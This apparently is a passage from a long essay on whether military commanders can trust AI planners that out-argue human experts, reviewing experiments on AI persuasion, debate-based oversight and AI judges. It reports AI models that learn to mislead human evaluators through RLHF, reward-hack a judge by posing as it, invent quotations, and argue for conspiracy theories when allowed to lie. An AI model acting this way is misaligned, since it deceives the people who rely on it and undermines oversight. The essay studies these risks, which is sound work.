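Tizard and Team B both argued better than their opponents. Tizard was also closer to the truth, but Team B was further from it, at least on weapons. Nobody can estimate from these two cases how often the better arguer is right, because historians remember disputes that were bitter or expensive, or whose loser later looked wise, and hardly anyone writes about the many staff meetings in which the officer with the better answers was right.

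This could badly mislead readers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the better arguer was right in 70 of 100 disputes, and historians cover half of the 30 cases in which the better arguer was wrong but only a tenth of the other 70. Their books would then contain 15 cases in which the better arguer was wrong and 7 in which the better arguer was right. A reader would conclude that the better arguer is wrong about two times in three, when the true figure is three in ten.

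Judging advice by its outcome adds another error. If the commander's AI correctly gives a crossing an 80 per cent chance of success, one in five such crossings will still fail, and people will remember that the AI recommended it. Cherwell's estimate can be criticised mainly because he had seen evidence against it when he wrote. Team B's forecast of 500 bombers is harder to judge by the evidence available at the time, since a reasonable analyst in 1976 could have thought that many possible without thinking it likely.

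A headquarters could collect better evidence from its own exercises. Before anyone knew the result, an officer with no stake in the plans would record what each adviser predicted and which one had left objections unanswered. He would have to do this for every dispute, including the dull ones. The commander would learn more about how far to trust the better arguer on her staff from a few dozen such records than from either of these famous quarrels.

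## Whether being right still helps an AI that out-argues experts

Researchers can test an AI in thousands of arguments, whereas nobody can rerun the quarrel between Tizard and Cherwell. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with one persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI.

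Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their old conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points, down from 6.0 points when estimated in the same way. The debaters may have learned something, but their own gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

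The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

### Thirty-seven claims to answer

The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far they moved opinion, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

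Volume matters to Goldman's criterion because an adviser gets credit for every point the rival leaves unanswered. Suppose the chief of staff writes as fast as an elite debater and spends one message on each claim. Answering 37 claims will take him the full 59 minutes the commander has. The AI can make that many in about a quarter of an hour, so he will leave most of its points unanswered whether the northern plan is good or bad. A count of unanswered points would mainly measure how fast each side writes.

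The chief of staff could answer only the three or four claims on which the plan depends, as a good officer would. But the commander can't tell from his silence whether the other points were trivial or unanswerable. If she gives both advisers the same time and the same few words per turn, she can learn more from an unanswered point, because he had a fair chance to answer it. These limits would not make the two advisers equally skilled at debate, though. Even at human length and speed, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, and few chiefs of staff can debate at a world champion's level.

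### What a change of opinion leaves out

None of this is dialectical superiority, because each conversation had one persuader and no rival. The researchers measured how far opinions moved, and a persuader could have moved them without answering any objections. The participants were people who take online surveys, not trained officers, and they faced no consequences for holding a mistaken view about public policy.

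Some results suggest that the AI's lead might shrink in a headquarters but not disappear. The lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, although knowing about a policy issue reflects much less expertise than thirty years' military service. The AI also changed what people did with small sums of money. Participants who could keep or donate a £1 bonus gave about 15 pence more to Save the Children after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

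Other features of the experiments probably favoured the AI. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and they were strangers to the people they were persuading. A chief of staff can speak to his commander in person and already has her trust. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this matters less for a commander who acts on what she believes the same day.

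### More facts, fewer of them true

The policy proposals had no right answers, so these experiments could not show whether the AI persuades better when it is right. Individual claims are easier to check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked 466,769 of them from an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 British adults. It rated 81 per cent accurate, but several of the methods that made an AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

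One of these methods deliberately optimised for persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, an AI that predicted how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the percentage of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o, so a military contractor would not need a frontier laboratory's budget to do the same.

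Telling GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence did more damage. With this instruction, only 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of the model were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, this one changed opinions most. It led GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims in a conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the model may have run short of true ones.

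The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training also does not always make an AI less accurate. Models trained to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations became 4.9 points more accurate, though not significantly more persuasive.

Still, an AI makes more false claims when someone uses every available means to make it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings made 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven false claims instead of one, and a chief of staff would have to find the seven among 22 while the conversation continued.

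### Arguing for right and wrong answers

An adviser can make false claims in support of a good plan, so the commander also needs to know whether an AI persuades better when its conclusion is right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

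The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. On average, however, its listeners did no better than people who took the quiz alone, because its bad advice cancelled out the gains from its good advice.

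The average slightly understates the advantage of being right, because people who get 70 per cent right by themselves have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. By the table's figures, Claude corrected a net 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled a net 22 per cent of those that would have been right. But many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, which people give up easily, while someone who knew the right answer could resist. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, likewise found an advantage for the truth mainly when listeners were already confident. If the advantage depends on what the listener knows, a commander can't expect much of it on questions she knows little about, such as how fast the enemy reserve can move at night.

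The quiz takers grew warier of Claude. At first, they chose the answer it argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they did with human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with human persuaders barely changed how often quiz takers followed them. A commander might therefore discount an AI quickly, but only after catching it defending something false.

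An AI's choice of words may not reveal how persuasive it is. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more absolute terms, such as "completely" and "totally", and that this statistically explained part of its lead. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI used fewer such terms than the human persuaders and still won.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

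In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. Their position is closer to the commander's than that of the quiz takers, many of whom knew the answers. The researchers instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false, so an AI that argued against one was usually right.

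The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were allowed to lie, they moved people about as far towards a false belief as away from one. In the first two experiments, participants also thought that the AI arguing for the false belief had stronger arguments and gave them more new information. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the AI arguing against it received higher ratings.

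Very large changes of mind are a partial exception. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. If only a shift that large counted as a win, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.3. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since belief started at 55 on average and had slightly more room to fall than to rise. But the later experiments showed the same pattern, so a commander may have somewhat better evidence that an AI is right if it has changed their mind by a large amount rather than a small one.

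Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting the theories by about two thirds. In 15 per cent of those conversations it failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest it still persuaded people, though less effectively, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A commander who orders her planner to state only facts would probably also find that it still defends bad plans successfully, but less often.

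GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models. It tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to, although they had allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average. A persuasive case from a model like this would be much better evidence, because the model usually declines to argue for something false. But its refusals depend on recognising that the claim is false, and its training data could cover chemtrails but not whether the northern bank will hold tanks tonight.

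Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when defending their own beliefs, even when only one AI advised the judge, so a model whose beliefs are usually correct might persuade more often when it is right. But the judge was also an AI, and across repeated consultations on a given question it chose the same side 78 per cent of the time, whichever model was arguing and whichever side that model took. The judge may already have shared the persuaders' beliefs, since language models learn from much of the same text. The questions were also matters of opinion, so the finding doesn't show that correct beliefs are more persuasive than mistaken ones. An AI that sincerely overestimates how long the enemy reserve will take would also be defending its own belief.

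### How a planner could learn to persuade

In most of these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. An army would presumably ask for good plans, but a developer that measured success by what officers thought of the plans could still end up optimising its AI planner for persuasion. Developers would be tempted to use this measure because officers can rate a plan within minutes, whereas armies carry out few of the plans their staffs write.

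Suppose a developer asks officers to approve or reject each plan an AI planner produces, and keeps the version that gets the most approvals. In the invented figures below, version B plans better than version A. Version C plans no better than A but explains its plans more convincingly.

| Version | Plans that are sound | Officers approve sound / flawed plans | Total approved | Approved plans that are sound |
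|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% / 40% | 58% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 70% / 40% | 61% | 80% |
| C | 60% | 85% / 75% | 81% | 63% |

The developer keeps version C, whose approved plans are the least likely to be sound. Nobody wanted this outcome, as the officers rated the plans honestly and the developer was trying to please its customers. An officer's approval is also now weaker evidence that a plan is sound, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 for version C, compared with 1.75 for versions A and B.

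Adoption rates could have the same effect. A developer might send two versions of an adviser to different headquarters and keep the one that staffs used more, or the one whose recommendations commanders accepted more often. Either figure could rise because the advice had improved or because it had become harder to resist. No one can tell which from a count of users, such as the 1.7 million that Fortune reported for GenAI.mil.

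Sales demonstrations select for persuasiveness before an army starts using a planner. A panel of senior officers might watch ten companies' planners each defend a course of action for an hour, with no way to find out which plans would have worked. Even if no company had trained its planner to persuade, the army would tend to buy a persuasive one, much as the lawyers in Gross's survey ended up with witnesses who had an impressive manner. The losing companies would then have a reason to imitate the winner.

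Researchers have seen the first of these routes outside the armed forces. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which developers reward a model for answers that people are likely to approve. On reading questions and programming tasks, models trained this way learned to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them that wrong answers were right. The researchers also tried rewarding a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had not been rewarded for explaining itself well, and evaluators often marked its answers "unsure". Officers might similarly underrate a military planner that had become more accurate through this kind of training.

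Later evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using a reward model that predicted changes of opinion, rather than approval, slightly reduced accuracy. They found a much larger drop between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in between, but outsiders cannot see what the new training rewarded, so they cannot tell whether rewarding user approval caused the drop. GPT-5.2's refusals suggest that a developer can also move a model in the opposite direction.

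None of these experiments used a fielded military planner or officers' ratings of one. They make the routes plausible but are not evidence that any system in service has followed them. A headquarters could test its own planner by mixing plans with known flaws among the real ones, having the planner defend them all, and recording how often officers approved the flawed ones. If that rate rose after an update while the planner's other results stayed the same, the update probably made the planner more persuasive but no better at planning.

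### Explanations for wrong answers

Version C does harm because its explanations get flawed plans approved almost as easily as sound ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether real explanations do this. Participants judged an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They were high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. The last column of the table divides the first percentage by the second.

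| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 1.11 |
| An explanation in its favour | 74% | 58% | 1.28 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 1.29 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues describe the full reasoning and the one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, though their figures are more favourable than that. An explanation in the answer's favour raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points and of right answers by 14, so participants who saw it could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than those who saw only the answer. Perhaps they could follow enough of the science to notice some bad steps, which would give them a little direct argumentative justification.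 Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 205 participants. People who based their trust on the AI's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59 out of 7), while those who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less.

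The arguments for and against did best in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. They were the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones, though again by only a few points. A commander can get something similar by telling her planner to give the best case against its own recommendation. But participants called the two-sided explanations helpful 72 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the one-sided ones, so a developer who relied on officers' ratings might well remove the case against.

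## Whether debates between equal AIs lead judges to the truth

A headquarters could make sure the commander hears the case against a plan by having a copy of the AI planner argue against it. How much she can learn from the verdict depends on the truth advantage. Researchers can measure this by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and counting how often judges pick the right one.

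### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the most encouraging results. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds and could quote from the story. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, other judges took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

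| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

For human judges, a win in debate therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 7 (0.88 divided by 0.12), three times the 2.33 in the earlier invented example.

The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive. A model wrote several drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the draft most likely to persuade a judge. The second model had not read the story and didn't know which answer was right. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did.

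Like the more convincing version of the planner in the earlier example, a more persuasive consultant does harm because judges accept its wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones. The consultants here argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who was always persuaded would be right 50 per cent of the time.

In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so a general gain in skill cancels out. Khan and colleagues rated each debater as chess federations rate players, with one rating for defending right answers and another for wrong ones. If the first rating is higher by A points, and the right side wins a share p of the debates between two copies, then

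p / (1 − p) = 10^(A/400)

When a judge is right 76 per cent of the time, the rating for defending right answers is 200 points higher than the rating for defending wrong ones. Adding 100 points to both ratings would leave this lead, and the judge's accuracy, unchanged. In the experiment the lead grew as models became more persuasive, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

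The human judges' mistakes suggest why. In the debates they got wrong, Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the right answer had usually argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. Picking the best of several drafts could correct that, since the story contained better quotations. In consultancies, judges most often went wrong by failing to draw out a key quotation from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to supply it. The researchers also suspect that the models' earlier training had already made them better at defending right answers than wrong ones, which left a lone consultant more room to improve at misleading people.

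A small test with newer methods found a similar contrast. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave an AI ten programming problems and selected the draft, out of up to 20, that most impressed a judge. This made the AI more successful with the judge but less accurate. Adding one round from a critic removed the effect.

These results support the matched-opponent view, but Khan and colleagues caution that they depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They also found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds, so the commander may learn less from her hour of questioning than she expects.

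### Judges who start with the wrong belief

A commander rarely comes to a debate with an open mind. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had no strong opinions beforehand, so that experiment could not show whether debate overcomes a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested this. Its ten topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text to quote from, debated a narrower question on the same topic in three turns of up to 100 words each.

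| What the human judges saw or did | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it looks less impressive in raw numbers. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Because this group happened to start well below 50 per cent, a debate that just confused everyone into guessing would have produced about half of the improvement. If all 92 had tossed coins, 53 or more would have been right about one time in eleven.

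The votes give firmer support. The researchers ran no new debates for them, but combined judgments they had already collected, giving more weight to judges who had said they were more confident. This works because more confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61 per cent of judgments were right after the debate, compared with 74 per cent among judges who put their confidence at 75 or higher out of 100. In the experiment with hidden stories, the figure for judges at least 75 per cent sure was 94 per cent. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who talked the debate over with others were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the conversation and 62.2 per cent after it.

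A commander could easily copy this by having five officers read the transcript separately and hand in a written verdict and confidence level before anyone speaks. But officers who share a doctrine may also share a mistake, which a vote would not correct.

### AI judges

Five officers are hard to spare at night, so a headquarters might ask a smaller AI to judge instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested this. The table shows how often several models chose the right answer before and after reading the same kind of debate.

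| AI judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The training data for most of these models probably included the facts, so the debate could add little. Gemma, a small model, answered correctly nearly three-quarters of the time without a debate, but did no better than chance after a debate between two copies of a much stronger model.

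The researchers then instructed the judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate made some models more accurate, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. But it pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent when that belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was false.

After the debates, panels of AI judges discussed what they had read, and they were sometimes more easily talked out of right answers than wrong ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a judge who alone held the wrong answer, even though the judges with wrong answers had been slightly less confident. Panels of seven copies showed a similar gap. In panels that mixed models from different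 companies, judges with wrong answers were instead more likely to change their minds.

This is weak evidence against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judges in these discussions were not trained debaters competing for a verdict, and models told to hold a false belief may simply have followed that instruction more rigidly. The practical lesson is that a panel of copies of one model mostly followed its majority, and requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

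### A critic worth checking

A judge who can see all the evidence needs different help from one who cannot read the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the first case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer, so the arrangement resembles a military headquarters more closely than most debate experiments do.

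The experiment covered five pairings of debater and judge. In three of them, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher when it heard a critic as well as the proposer defending its solution. In the other two, adding the critic made almost no difference. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect solutions. Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more right ones.

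In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked much less and tended just to summarise the disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense. If the southern AI says that a bridge will bear only 20 tonnes, the commander gains more by sending an engineer to check it than by noting that her advisers disagree.

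Elasky and colleagues also removed the later rounds, in which the two AIs answered each other, and the judges did just as well. Goldman's criterion, which is based on who answered whose points, concerns exactly those rounds. In this experiment, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening objection. A commander short of time could ask for one written critique and skip the exchange.

### When following the better adviser works as well

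Some researchers doubt that the two AIs should be opponents. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models from different companies looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer. The researchers used 620 very hard exam questions on which the models initially gave different answers, one of them correct. Small models acted as judges.

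| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. This may be because the judges were weak, since debate did about three points better than collaboration when the judges were stronger.

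The figure of 62.1 per cent is weak evidence about judging, however. The two AIs ended in agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time, right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". A commander in the same position would hear two advisers who had at first disagreed recommend the same crossing, and would no longer have the disagreement that might have warned her.

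A judge might do just as well by following whichever AI has the better record. In each pair, one model was right much more often than the other. Across both pairs, a judge who always followed that model would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with collaborative discussion. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judges were right 67.6 per cent of the time after discussion, against 64.9 per cent for the better model alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, discussion did worse, at 56.5 per cent against 64.4. A headquarters would have to apply Goldman's track-record test, using past exercises to learn which model to follow.

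Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people also find it hard to do better than deferring to the AI. In one experiment, 192 participants answered difficult questions with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who chatted with it and 73 per cent for those who also saw one argument for each answer. The experiment used an old model, GPT-3.5, and a single round of argument, so it is weak evidence against longer debates. It does suggest a useful minimum standard, which is that a debate should leave the commander at least as accurate as her planner.

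### Training planners through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI. The results there are better, but they come with a warning for anyone who wants to use the trained critic as an adviser. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit mistakes in how the judge scored its answers, which is known as reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained commentary in which it posed as another participant, such as the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

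The researchers then gave the model an opponent, a copy that earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, closing 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent that the model reached when trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its best level instead of collapsing. A developer of military planners would value this stability, because nobody can tell when to stop training without correct answers to compare against.

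The researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for getting solutions rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. Without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing more. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations. Letting the other side reply made that judge more reliable, so exchanging replies can help when the judge is weak, even though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from it.

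Wells and colleagues (2026), in a research update on similar training, describe a critic that first said a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when nobody could respond. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the AI that wrote the solutions still improved.

The training can therefore improve the planner while making the debate worse. If a critic attacks sound and unsound plans equally fiercely, its objections have a likelihood ratio near 1. Training a northern planner this way might improve its plans, but the developer should test how often the critic from the same training accepts a sound plan before giving that critic to the commander.

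### From test questions to a river crossing

At present a commander is more likely to get a single model's answer than a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy, which did not help human judges in the October 2026 experiment.

Suppose her headquarters does arrange a debate. Other evidence has made her 80 per cent confident in the northern plan, and officers who don't know about that evidence judge the transcript. If exactly one plan is right, the experiments have very different implications for what she should do next.

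| Judges' accuracy taken from | Likelihood ratio of a win | Her confidence if the north wins | Her confidence if the north loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, hidden stories (88%) | 7.3 | 97% | 35% |
| AI judges, hidden stories (76%) | 3.2 | 93% | 56% |
| Humans, weighted vote (65.3%) | 1.9 | 88% | 68% |
| Humans, one judge (57.6%) | 1.4 | 84% | 75% |

Only the first row would make her change her mind. Under the other three, the north remains the better bet whichever side wins.

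The first row is also the least like her situation, because a debater can quote the sentence in the story that settles the question. She can get similar evidence about bridge limits, supply tables and intercepted orders, but no document records what the enemy commander will decide tomorrow. The lower figures come from questions without verified quotations, though somebody already knew those answers too. The debaters argued for assigned answers, one of which was always right, whereas both crossings might fail. The questions were also hard because the facts were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning, as a timetable for moving a corps does.

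Other differences are in her favour. The human judges were recruited online from the public and read a few hundred words on an unfamiliar subject. She has thirty years' experience, a staff to check claims and a strong reason to pay attention. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* that more capable AI judges did better in debates about factual questions, while making the debaters more capable did not change the results. If the same is true of people, an experienced officer should get more from a debate than a novice would, though nobody has measured how much more with a real war plan.

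Until someone does, 58 per cent is a poor basis for an order that she cannot take back. Suppose she would lose nine times as much from a failed crossing as she would gain by crossing successfully tonight instead of waiting. She should then cross only if she is more than 90 per cent sure of success. Starting from an even chance, she would need eight independent debates, each decided for the north by a single judge of this accuracy. Debates between the same two copies, arguing from the same data, would not be independent.

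## Whether a commander can check the plan instead of the argument

The commander could have her staff verify as much of the northern plan as possible, and she could judge each adviser by how often its earlier advice was right. This would replace sitting through eight debates and scoring the arguments.

Goldman rated track records highly, but he also saw a puzzle in them. A novice can't count how often an expert was right without knowing the right answers, and she doesn't know them. His solution is that some answers later become exoteric, meaning that a novice can check them, as with the eclipse forecast. Likewise, someone with no training can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but she can see that it runs again once the mechanic has finished. If one mechanic's repairs keep working, she can infer that he has some special knowledge without learning what it is.

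The commander learns more from a success that a guess was unlikely to produce. Goldman points out that a doctor who finds the right medicine among tens of thousands is probably not guessing. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between a northern and a southern crossing would be right half the time. An expert who is always right is twice as likely to choose correctly, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the adviser instead correctly names the hour, out of the next 48, in which the enemy reserve will reach the river, the ratio is 48. The commander would learn about as much from one such forecast as from five or six correct choices between crossings.

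Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find out experts' records. But he thinks a few records can help novices judge other experts too, because an expert who has proved herself can train others and vouch for them. This counts in the chief of staff's favor, since proven officers taught him. An AI planner's good record is weaker evidence that a new version of it will do well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4o made much less accurate claims than an earlier one.

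### Sorting the plan's claims

A staff can check some parts of a plan before the commander gives the order, some only afterwards, and some perhaps never.

| Claim in the northern plan | When the staff could check it |
|---|---|
| The corps has enough fuel for three days | Now, by measuring what is in the depots |
| The bridge behind the river will bear 30 tonnes | Now, by inspecting it |
| 600 vehicles can cross two pontoon bridges in four hours | Now, by arithmetic and a rehearsal |
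| The enemy reserve needs thirty hours to reach the northern bank | Afterwards, if she crosses in the north |
| The enemy will weaken the south to defend the north | Afterwards, if she crosses in the north |
| A successful crossing will push the enemy's government to negotiate | Perhaps never, since other events could have the same effect |

Some claims, like the third, take little expertise to check. If each bridge takes one vehicle every 40 seconds, 300 vehicles need 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the plan works with time to spare. At one vehicle a minute they need five hours, which is too long for the plan to work. An officer can find out which rate is right by timing the vehicles with a stopwatch at the rehearsal.

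Checks like this can show that a plan will fail, but they can't make the commander more confident in the plan than she is in the parts they don't cover. Suppose the plan will succeed if and only if its logistics are correct and the enemy reacts as predicted. She gives the logistics a 70 per cent chance and the enemy's reaction a 60 per cent chance, and treats the two as independent, so the plan has a 42 per cent chance. If her staff find a fatal error in the logistics, the plan will fail unless it is changed. If they confirm every figure, the chance rises to 60 per cent, and further logistics checks can't raise it.

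A commander who demands checkable claims from her planner may also get a plan built around goals that are easy to measure. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics, citing Robert McNamara's use of the "body count" in Vietnam. Officers could count enemy dead far more easily than they could judge whether they were winning the war.

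### The trial at Nellis

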